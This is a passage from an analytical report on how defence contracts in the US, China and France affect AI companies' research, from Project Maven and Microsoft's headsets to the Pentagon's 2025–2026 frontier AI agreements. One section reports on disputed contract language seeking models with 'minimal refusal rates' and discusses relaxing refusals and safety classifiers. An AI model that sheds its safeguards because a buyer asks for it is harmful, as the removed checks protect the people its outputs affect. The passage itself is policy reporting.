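The evidence on direction comes mostly from small firms. Half of the applicants in the Air Force study had five employees or fewer, and Howell and colleagues classed the other half as "large". For a five-person company, $50,000 pays for somebody's time and gives investors a reason to believe that a large customer is interested. A frontier AI company with billions of dollars of private capital doesn't need the Air Force's help to attract investors, and it can do a $50,000 study without moving anyone off its main model.

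One Air Force result supports applying the findings to commercial companies. Among firms outside aerospace and defence, open awards had a 16.4-point advantage over specified awards in leading to later contracts, compared with 9.4 points when Howell and colleagues included every proposal. Letting firms propose their own uses may therefore be a sensible way to buy AI too. That would be a reason to expect the military to adopt more commercial AI, but not to expect AI companies to change their research.

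The industry-wide estimates include large firms, but they average over industries such as aerospace in which governments have paid for research for decades. In those industries, a defence budget can change what a whole workforce does. Studies of Chinese AI firms come closer in technology, but those firms sell to a very different state.

The methods are also hard to apply to frontier AI because only a handful of companies build frontier models. A cut-off comparison needs hundreds of applicants, including many winners and losers who scored nearly the same. An instrumental variable needs variation across many firms or industries. For frontier AI, the better evidence will probably be the kind historians use.

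None of these studies measures the effect of threats, either. They relate research to money that firms received or narrowly missed, but a firm that changes its product to avoid exclusion may receive no additional money.

In the fields Goolsbee studied, the government spent enough to raise the pay of people whom private firms also wanted to hire. The reverse may be true in AI, where private companies have the larger budgets and so probably raise what the Defense Department and its traditional contractors must pay researchers.

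## Google's Project Maven contract and Microsoft's headset contract, 2017–2025

Google and Microsoft could easily fund their research without the Defense Department, but each took on a military project close to its commercial work. Google helped the department recognise objects in drone video, then left the project after employees objected. Microsoft built augmented-reality headsets, which lay computer images over what the wearer sees. It handed the contract to another company after soldiers had done worse with the headset than without it.

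### What Google did for Project Maven

By 2017, surveillance drones were recording more video than military analysts could watch. That April, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven with a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Breaking Defense (2017) reported that the project's first job was to sort the drone video. An article on the Department of War website describes the immediate aim as detecting 38 classes of objects, especially for the fight against Islamic State.

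To build this kind of software, people label the vehicles, buildings and other objects in stored video, and engineers train a model until its labels mostly match the human ones. The model can then mark likely objects in new video for an analyst to check. Commercial image recognition works in much the same way, so the Department wanted help from technology companies.

Maven's early results were poor, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Special operators in Somalia, where the software was first deployed, found it useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, although more than half of its detections were wrong. By the end of 2018, Maven had reached over 60 sites.

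Google worked on Maven through another contractor, ECS Federal. The head of its cloud business told employees the contract was for "only" $9 million, but internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) showed that the sales team expected much more. The whole deal was valued in one email at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, according to Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018). The team hoped the deal would grow to $250 million a year. VentureBeat (2018) reported that Google had competed with Amazon for the work, which was described in the emails as "directly related" to a cloud-computing contract worth billions.

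Most of the contract's value to Google therefore lay in later orders. Assuming a profit margin of 10 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, Google would have earned $1.5 million in the first 18 months and $25 million in each year that revenue reached the hoped-for level. The cloud contract could have been worth far more.

### The protest and the AI Principles

Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018, according to The Daily Dot, and several resigned. On 1 June Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. Six days later it published its AI Principles, which ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The principles did not rule out all military work, and Google never fully renounced it, as The Intercept pointed out in 2019.

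Hiring a separate team for a defence contract does not protect a firm's main research if the people doing that research object to the contract. Suppose a defence project is worth $45 million more to the firm than the next-best use of its money, and each resignation costs $1 million in recruitment and lost work. Then 45 resignations would cancel the project's advantage, even if nobody on the defence team leaves.

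Opposition of that size can arise even if most researchers are not against military work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies in 2019. According to an article on CSET's website, 38 per cent were positive about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, 39 per cent were neutral and 24 per cent were negative. Only 7 per cent were extremely negative. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) suggested that interesting problems and the Department's budget attracted many of the professionals.

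In a company with 1,000 AI staff who held the same views, 240 would be negative about such work and 70 extremely negative. Those 70 alone could account for the 45 resignations. But the survey is only a rough guide. CSET sent it to several thousand people, so at best a few per cent replied, and those with strong views either way may have been more likely to answer. It also asked about defence projects in general, which is different from learning that one's own employer is helping to analyse drone video.

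### Did the protest change research?

The protest changed Google's contracting. Google gave up a project that its sales team had expected to grow more than tenfold, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company became wary of any defence work.

The effect on the Defense Department was smaller. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team kept using them while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place.

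One member of the Maven team says that Google's resistance delayed the work and that people died as a result. He argues that AI on drone cameras would have prevented the American strike that killed ten Afghan civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. It is difficult to blame Google's employees for those deaths, because Apple's purchase also interrupted the work and Maven's early software was often wrong even while Google was still involved.

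There is much less reason to think the protest changed what Google researched. In response, the company dropped a customer and adopted a policy on how its technology could be used, but neither step required it to stop work on image recognition. The protest may have prevented a change in Google's research. VentureBeat reported that Google had planned to increase its AI research for military drones, and a business earning $250 million a year would probably have had its own researchers. Even with such a business, Google's commercial research might have continued as before.

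Maven had more influence on Palantir, a data-analysis company whose business with the Department had appeared to be winding down. In 2018 the project's leaders began working with Palantir and others on a platform to display video, other data and Maven's detections together. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in 2022 to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in a day. One member of the team said Maven "brought Palantir back to life". Palantir needed the customer and built a new product for it, but it is unclear from this whether the company's civilian products changed.

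### Why Google dropped the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its commitments on weapons and surveillance. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, among other things, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

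Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that the technology "has evolved rapidly" since 2018 (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*). They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together (Fortune, 2025).

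The competition argument is the stronger of the two. If authoritarian governments can get military AI from their own companies, a refusal by Google weakens democracies without making war less automated. The change in the technology is a good reason to revise the principles, but it does not explain why Google had to drop the limit on weapons. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new language was vague enough to allow work on both weapons and surveillance. The revision came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration, but the timing alone cannot establish a connection.

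The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Google then signed agreements with the Defense Department in 2025 and 2026, so the protest now seems to have delayed the company's defence business more than permanently changed it.

About 1,000 employees signed a new protest letter in 2026, compared with thousands in 2018, and Google did not back down. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She added that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' position.

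Refusing the government had also become more dangerous, because the Trump administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it rejected similar terms. If refusal would cost the company in the earlier example another $350 million in lost business, the number of resignations needed to make the project a bad deal would rise from 45 to 395.

### The Army's order for HoloLens headsets

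Microsoft's managers remained willing to supply the Army, but they could not give it a headset that soldiers wanted to wear. The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) programme started from HoloLens, a headset Microsoft had put on sale in 2016. The Army wanted a tougher version that would show soldiers maps, night vision and the view from their weapon sights.

Microsoft's agreement for about 120,000 headsets had a ceiling of $21.88 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) dates it to November 2018, while MeriTalk gives March 2021. The earlier date probably refers to the prototype agreement and the later one to production. Both stages used other transaction agreements, and the production terms were fixed-price.

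| Version | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5,000 bought in 2022 | Soldiers hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, than with existing equipment |
| 1.1 | 5,000 bought in 2023 | Had a better low-light sensor, but the Army did no operational testing |
| 1.2 | About 400 prototypes | The Army judged it good enough but too expensive to make in large numbers |

Soldiers who tried early versions of the headset reported headaches, nausea, and eye and neck strain. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army had never decided what level of acceptance by soldiers would count as success, and warned that it could waste the full $21.88 billion. The Army called this warning "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army’s futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*. Army Secretary Christine Wormuth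 told senators she was "pretty comfortable" with the programme, according to Defense Daily's *Army Senior Leaders ‘Didn’t Fully Agree’ With DoD IG’s Findings On IVAS*.

The auditors were right about the headset, but the loss was smaller than they had warned. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) estimates the cost at $1.8 billion, about 8 per cent of the contract's ceiling. The nearly 10,000 headsets from the first two versions are going into storage, except for some that the Army may use for testing.

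The Army and GAO disagree about version 1.2, the last version of the headset. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that it had sufficiently improved low-light performance and reliability (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*). GAO found that it did not adequately fix the problems users had reported, including poor vision in low light and weight on the helmet. The Army cancelled the operational assessment that might have settled the disagreement.

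Microsoft asked in February 2025 to transfer the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company, and the Army agreed in April, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, by the Department's testing office, DOT&E. The Army also decided not to test, produce or field any more versions. It has since given Anduril a $159 million contract and the start-up Rivet a $195 million contract to develop prototypes of a successor.

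### Why the ceiling did not save HoloLens

Microsoft stopped making HoloLens 2, the commercial model, in autumn 2024, several months before it asked to leave the Army contract. It told UploadVR at the time that it was still "fully committed" to the military version (*Microsoft Is Discontinuing HoloLens 2, With No Replacement*).

The contract could not sustain Microsoft's commercial headset line because most of the money under its ceiling never arrived. The Army could stop ordering when tests went badly, and Congress grew reluctant to pay. According to TechYes' *Congress says the Army can’t spend $400 million buying Microsoft HoloLens headsets*, Congress refused about $400 million for up to 6,900 headsets but funded work on an improved version.

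Larger orders might not have helped much either. HoloLens 2 cost $3,499, which was too much for most consumers, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Has Discontinued its HoloLens 2 Headset* notes. The Army asked for $255 million to buy 3,162 version 1.2 displays, or about $81,000 each. If each doubling of output had cut the cost by 15 per cent, an invented but fairly generous rate, the 3.6 or so doublings from 10,000 headsets to 120,000 would have lowered it to roughly $45,000, still about 13 times the price of a HoloLens 2.

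Part of the difference came from features, such as night-vision sensors, that offices and factories had little reason to buy. In the 1960s a computer maker could use the same kind of logic circuit as a missile designer, so military orders made the circuits cheaper for civilian customers too. Microsoft's military headset had become too different from the commercial one for military orders to have the same effect.

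Some of the Army's requirements might still have been useful to civilians. Reviewers complained that HoloLens 2 had a narrow field of view, while the early Army headsets offered 70 degrees. Microsoft could have used a wider display from the military project in a new HoloLens, but it reportedly cancelled HoloLens 3, and its rivals meanwhile released better headsets.

The Army project may have hurt the commercial one by taking up engineers' time. The evidence is thin, since the press report attributed the cancellation to "confusion and strategic uncertainty" inside Microsoft. The head of its mixed-reality business left in 2022, and the division had large layoffs in each of the next two years. Any of these could have ended HoloLens even without the Army contract.

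Microsoft then turned to software and services for other companies' headsets, such as Meta's Quest. Anduril developed its own military headset, EagleEye, and moved the battery from the soldier's head to a chest plate because of the complaints about neck pain. Anduril builds products for armed forces, so it has more reason than Microsoft to keep redesigning a headset until soldiers will wear it.

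## State contracts with private AI firms in China and France

An American defence contract mainly offers an AI firm money and the prospect of more orders. Chinese police forces also give firms access to surveillance video that no private company could collect. The French armed forces ministry offers preferred domestic supplier status to Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds language models. Access to the video or preferred supplier status could influence a firm's research more than the payment does.

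### Military-civil fusion and who wins the contracts

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of integrating the civilian and defence industries so that the armed forces can use civilian technology. Deng Xiaoping had begun with the reverse in 1978, encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. One aim of fusion is to let private firms compete for contracts that used to go almost entirely to state-owned companies. Officials now use the term less in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

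*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, examines who wins these contracts, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. At least 1,560 organisations won a contract, and the table covers the 338 that won two or more. A "nontraditional vendor" here is a company that does not describe itself as state-owned, which differs from the American legal definition.

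| Type of winner | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value ($ million) | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | 242.9 | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 43.4 | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 100.8 | $170,048 |

The study's averages imply the figure of about 410. Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. China Electronics Technology Group won the most contracts of any state-owned company, with 90, while iFlytek Digital won the most of any nontraditional vendor, with 20.

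Some of the vendors labelled private are not fully private. The speech-recognition company iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but its own executives were behind the new owners. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the army a combat drone, received large investments from two regional governments. The notices also leave out secret contracts, and state-owned companies still dominate major weapons, so their true share of military AI spending is probably higher than the table shows.

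The contracts pay little. At an illustrative profit margin of 10 per cent, the average contract with a nontraditional vendor would earn the firm $17,000. McFaul and colleagues suggest that firms bid because of what a first contract can lead to. A firm that performs well may get access to contracts that the army awards by invitation or without competition, often at better margins than civilian work. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and a better reputation. American prototype agreements attract firms for much the same reason.

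It is harder to tell whether this prospect changed anyone's research. Two-thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them between 2015 and 2017, when the government was opening defence work to private firms. But Chinese technology companies were also multiplying for commercial reasons, and McFaul and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the policy. Tengden's founder had designed fighter aircraft at a state-owned company, so the firm resembles Anduril more than a civilian business that moved into defence. iFlytek Digital won a contract for a speech-processing and translation system, which is similar to work its former parent already did.

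Military contracts may also go to companies other than the one that does the underlying research. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies lead state-owned ones in army contracts for tools based on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so another company can build a military tool on one without paying DeepSeek or asking it to change anything.

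### Police contracts that come with data

The best evidence that Chinese state contracts can affect commercial AI comes from facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies contracts with police and other domestic security agencies rather than the military.

A facial-recognition system learns from large numbers of images of the same people at different angles. Police forces with street cameras have such images, and a firm can usually use them only if it works for the police. A 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm working for the police can use the video to train software that follows a suspect from camera to camera, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store.

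Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. For 919 firms, the first contract came from a security agency. They called a contract "data-rich" if the agency's district had more high-resolution cameras per head than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Of the 919 firms, 387 had data-rich first contracts and 532 had data-scarce ones. They measured the firms' output using the government's register of new software, and trained a program to sort the products by intended customer.

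They then compared each firm's output before and after its first contract, and compared the change between the two groups. In simplified form,

change in software releases = *β*₂ + *β*₁ × data-rich contract + firm and period effects

where *β*₂ is the change after a data-scarce contract and *β*₁ is the additional change after a data-rich one. Comparing only firms with security contracts removes much of the usual problem that stronger firms win government work. The results below are for three years after the contract, and the intervals follow from the published standard errors.

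| New software products | After a data-scarce contract | Extra after a data-rich contract | 95% interval for the extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 to 4.2 |

The extra commercial products amounted to about 20 per cent of what firms had released before their contracts. The benefit of the data outweighed any loss of commercial output from engineers writing police software instead of retail software.

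### Was it really the data?

Firms that received data-rich contracts were already older than the others and had more capital, averaging $35.3 million compared with $19.9 million. However, the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts, and the result barely changed when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the firms' earlier size and productivity.

Districts with many cameras might also offer larger contracts or richer local customers, so Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the contract's monetary value, local income and the tasks required. They again found about the same effect. The effect also remained when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they looked only at firms working outside their home province, where political connections should matter less.

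The main weakness is that Beraja and colleagues inferred which data each firm received from the number of cameras, without observing it directly, and some police forces may have shared much less than they had. The software that sorted products by customer was also right only 72 per cent of the time. If it labelled police products as commercial, part of the measured commercial effect would be an error. But mislabelling could explain the whole effect only if it affected about 40 per cent of the extra government products, and they report that the program classified government software very accurately.

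Firms could also have benefited indirectly, by learning to store and manage very large datasets, and they did release more data-management software after data-rich contracts. But adjusting for how much of this software a firm had made beforehand hardly changed the commercial result, so firms probably benefited more from reusing the data, or software trained on it.

The study provides weaker evidence on the direction of research because it mostly counts products. Firms released more software for recognising faces in video, which needs more data than recognising them in still pictures. This is consistent with a shift towards problems that police data can help solve, although these firms all worked on facial recognition already. An earlier version, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI could distort innovation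 as well as promote growth. For example, a firm that receives millions of pictures of faces through a contract has less reason to work on crop diseases, because it would have to collect those pictures itself.

Military contracts might not have the same effect. Armies often keep data on classified networks, and a firm that can remove neither the data nor the trained software has nothing to reuse. Some military data, such as sonar recordings of submarines, is also of little commercial interest.

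### France's agreement with Mistral AI

France's armed forces ministry signed a cooperation agreement with Mistral in March 2025 through its defence AI agency, AMIAD. The ministry said in a statement that the aim was a strategic rapprochement. They signed a broader framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. It runs for three years, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, and its value is undisclosed. Framework agreements usually set the terms for later orders, so even a published value might have been only a ceiling. For scale, the ministry's whole budget for defence AI was €130 million in 2024.

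The French armed forces ministry's framework agreement with Mistral AI lets the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the national aerospace research office, use the company's models, software and services (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). Mistral said it would run its products on French infrastructure and adapt its models to defence data. According to Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, the ministry's AI agency uses Mistral's products for work such as drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions.

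LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* reports that the ministry justified its choice by citing the quality of Mistral's research team and France's need to keep its technological lead. Army Recognition also sees a wish to avoid dependence on American suppliers, whose government could claim legal authority over data they hold. This gives Mistral some sales that a foreign rival could not easily win even with a better or cheaper model. Civilian ministries have also shown interest, and the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) set up a trial of one of Mistral's models across government departments.

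The protection is limited, however. Since December 2024 the French armed forces ministry has run its own platform, GenIAl, built on models that anyone can download. It had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025. The ministry built it partly to avoid the costs and delays of outside suppliers, and Mistral has to offer something better than GenIAl to win that work.

The arms procurement agency is also rewriting its contract clauses to demand open architectures, so that weapons and other systems can use AI from start-ups and the ministry's own agency, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). This could help Mistral sell into systems that the large arms companies control, but it could equally make Mistral easier to replace. The US Defense Department's VHDL requirement worked in a similar way.

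### Has the agreement changed Mistral's research?

Most of what is known about the agreement suggests that the ministry found a supplier whose products already suited it. Mistral sold models that customers could run on their own computers and had made customised products for companies such as TotalEnergies. Adapting a model to army documents is new work, but a separate team can do it without changing the company's main models.

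The joint research programme is more likely to change Mistral's direction. The company's page *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (Mistral AI, 2026) lists robotics, automation, embedded systems and models that handle both text and images among the themes. An embedded model has to run inside a machine such as a drone, often with little power and no connection to a data centre. If this work led to a small model for factory robots that Mistral had not planned before March 2025, that would be good evidence of military influence.

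According to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*, Mistral can also test its models on real military tasks and data. This access is less valuable than the street video the Chinese firms received, which had no good private substitute. A language model learns mostly from text that is available elsewhere, so army reports would add little to its general ability. The published terms do not specify whether Mistral may reuse anything it trains on those reports. It can presumably keep the experience it gains in installing models on secure networks, a service that banks and hospitals might also pay for. Recordings from military robots could be more useful than army reports, because far less such data exists.

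### Data, protected demand and cash

Suppose a firm's commercial project is worth $10 million. A state contract for a different project offers a margin of $0.5 million, $2 million in expected profit from later orders, and software with a commercial value of $6 million. The total is $8.5 million, so the firm declines. With these invented figures, the state could change its mind in any of three ways:

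- pay $2 million more;
- double the firm's chance of winning later orders, by excluding foreign rivals, which would add another $2 million in expected profit;
- supply data that raises the software's commercial value by a third, to $8 million.

All the offers bring the total to $10.5 million, but they affect commercial work differently. The firm can earn the extra cash or the protected orders with a separate defence team, which it may close when the state stops buying. It earns the $2 million from the data only by selling better products to civilians. Data is therefore more likely to change a firm's commercial research, if the firm is allowed to reuse it and could not get something similar elsewhere.

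The facial-recognition results support this, since a data-rich contract had a larger effect than a data-scarce one even after adjusting for contract value. They do not show that money is unimportant. Firms released 5.8 new commercial products in the three years after a data-scarce contract, three times the number that a data-rich contract added to that total. Firms would have released some of the 5.8 without any contract, but the payment and the customer probably helped as well.

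Protected demand may affect which companies survive to do research more than it affects what they study. If France kept Mistral in business when American competitors would otherwise have driven it out, all of Mistral's later research would depend partly on that decision, even if officials had never suggested a project. There is no sign yet that Mistral needs the ministry as much as Thinking Machines needed DARPA.

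Both kinds of help can hurt competitors. Beraja and colleagues note that giving data to selected firms may discourage new firms from entering the market, which could reduce innovation overall even while the selected firms release more products. A government can copy data at little expense, but the people in the video lose privacy, and the contract price does not include that loss.

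## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI companies, 2025–2026

The Defense Department offers frontier AI companies much the same mix of money, data and future orders that the French ministry offers Mistral. It signed a prototype agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and announced similar ones with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July. A lawsuit has since forced the department to release more than 400 pages of contract documents, so outsiders can read much of what it asked the companies to do.

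### What the Department bought

The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the agreements. CDAO (2025) announced a ceiling of $200 million for each company and said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. It also hoped the companies would better understand military needs. Commands could already use commercial models through other systems, including the Maven Smart System, so the agreements were mainly for adapting models to military work.

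The official notice of OpenAI's award, which HigherGov reproduces, describes a fixed-amount agreement for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains". When officials later extended the agreement by a year, its recorded potential value rose by one dollar from the roughly $2 million committed at signing. The other $198 million does not appear in the record, although the Department may record payments for classified work elsewhere.

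### What the contracts ask of the companies

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes documents from four agreements between the Pentagon and AI companies. The outlet obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements also provide for an exchange of information.

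| What the Department may give the companies | What the companies give the Department |
|---|---|
| Benchmark datasets for military uses | Access to their best language models |
| Briefings on missions and threats | Briefings on how models perform and how they may develop |
| Plans for adopting AI | Advice on its AI strategy |

The benchmark datasets are the item most likely to affect research. A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers, such as 1,000 supply reports in which specialists have marked every error. A developer tests each new version of a model on the tasks, finds where it does badly, and changes the training until the score improves. AI companies use these scores to decide whether a change is an improvement, so a buyer who supplies a good benchmark can influence development without ordering anything. The contract makes this aim explicit by providing the data and briefings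 "to inform development / release of technologies".

The Department also hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Analysts would try a model, engineers would collect its failures and adjust it, and the analysts would try again. The phrase could refer to adjusting the general model that everyone uses or a copy made for the military. Only adjustments to the general model would directly change a company's commercial product.

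The companies must also provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict what could go wrong with their upcoming models. The Department wants to avoid "strategic surprise" and needs the companies' help because only they have seen their unfinished models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the forecasts so far contain little evidence and focus on risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race. She has a point, because a company that warns about foreign military AI is also promoting its own. The Department could reduce the problem by paying someone with no commercial interest in the forecasts to check them.

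An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 lets the company place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. An engineer at a headquarters can see which requests the model handles badly and tell colleagues the same day. This feedback probably influences development more than occasional briefings do.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, sees engineers working "in lockstep" with the Department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The released text shows close cooperation, but the prototypes also cover logistics, and an "autonomous system" could be a supply truck or a weapon.

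### The disputed text on refusals

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. Many also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and answers and can block them. For example, the public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes. A military analyst may have a lawful reason to ask for such a ranking, so a supplier that wants this kind of work has to relax some refusals.

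What OpenAI agreed to is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that one version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

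An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" According to the company, the released document was a Department draft, and the Department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Department spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Department's handling of the document makes these denials hard to check. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct version without giving a date, and OpenAI did not provide it either. The Intercept is in a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but both OpenAI and the Department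 accept that the document came from the Department and question only whether the text was final.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Department asked for a model that would rarely refuse. The heading on testing and refining Mission Models also appears in the 27 February contract, but all the text below it is blacked out. OpenAI therefore seems to have agreed to do some work on special models, whatever the final definition is.

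Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals. Suppose a model refuses 200 out of 1,000 requests, and 180 of those 200 were legitimate. Engineers could cut the refusal rate from 20 to 2 per cent and the model would still refuse the 20 requests it should. To go below 2 per cent, they would have to remove real safeguards. The disputed text gives no number and does not specify which requests the Department had in mind.

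OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept argues that the deal's wording still permits whatever the government considers legal.

### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then refused to let Claude be used for all lawful purposes, and that the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a decision that a divided appeals panel upheld in September. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies to use their AI tools on those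 networks. The seven were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which by then had xAI's Grok models. The agreements permit "lawful operational use".

Emil Michael, the Department's research chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He argued that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. This is the Department's best argument for the new arrangement. Michael also said that people using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He is not a neutral judge of Anthropic, but the move itself suggests that the Department can replace a frontier model within months.

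The Department's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both cleared for sensitive unclassified data, joined it on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly at first. It had passed a million users by February, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, and had 1.3 million in May (Valinsky) and 1.7 million around the beginning of July (Edwards (2026), *Cameron Stanley*). The total was still 1.7 million in late September, when an official said that about 500,000 people used generative AI nearly every day (Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Before the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the Department had ever used generative AI.

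The next day's headline, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.7 million users since launch. Officials may have counted a person once for each model, or the total may have been out of date. The figure of half a million daily users is probably a better guide to how much the Department depends on the platform, although it was only an official's estimate.

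The public record suggests that ChatGPT Mil, at least, is close to the commercial product, although reporters have described the new models as "military-tuned". The Department called it both "tailored to warfighter needs" and "a familiar commercial experience". Its main features are chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, for work such as planning, policy and logistics, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. One use is filling in travel forms. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT Mil's approval took months of security testing.

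One official complained of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox. The official lacked ordinary commercial features, which the Department can provide without new research by the AI companies.

### The money and the companies' revenue

OpenAI's agreement now lasts two years, so its $200 million ceiling averages at most $100 million a year. The money committed averages about $1 million a year. The table compares these amounts with revenue, and the figures for xAI and for OpenAI after growth are illustrative.

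| Company | Defence payments a year | Revenue a year | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at signing, full ceiling | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI at signing, money committed | $1 million | $10 billion | 0.01% |
| OpenAI after growing fourfold, full ceiling | $100 million | $40 billion | 0.25% |
| Google's parent Alphabet, full ceiling | $100 million | $350 billion (2024) | 0.03% |
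| xAI, full ceiling | $100 million | $500 million | 20% |

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a Reuters account of the prospectus, Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That figure covers all agencies, so the defence share must be lower still, but it may leave out sales through partners such as Palantir, depending on how Anthropic counts them.

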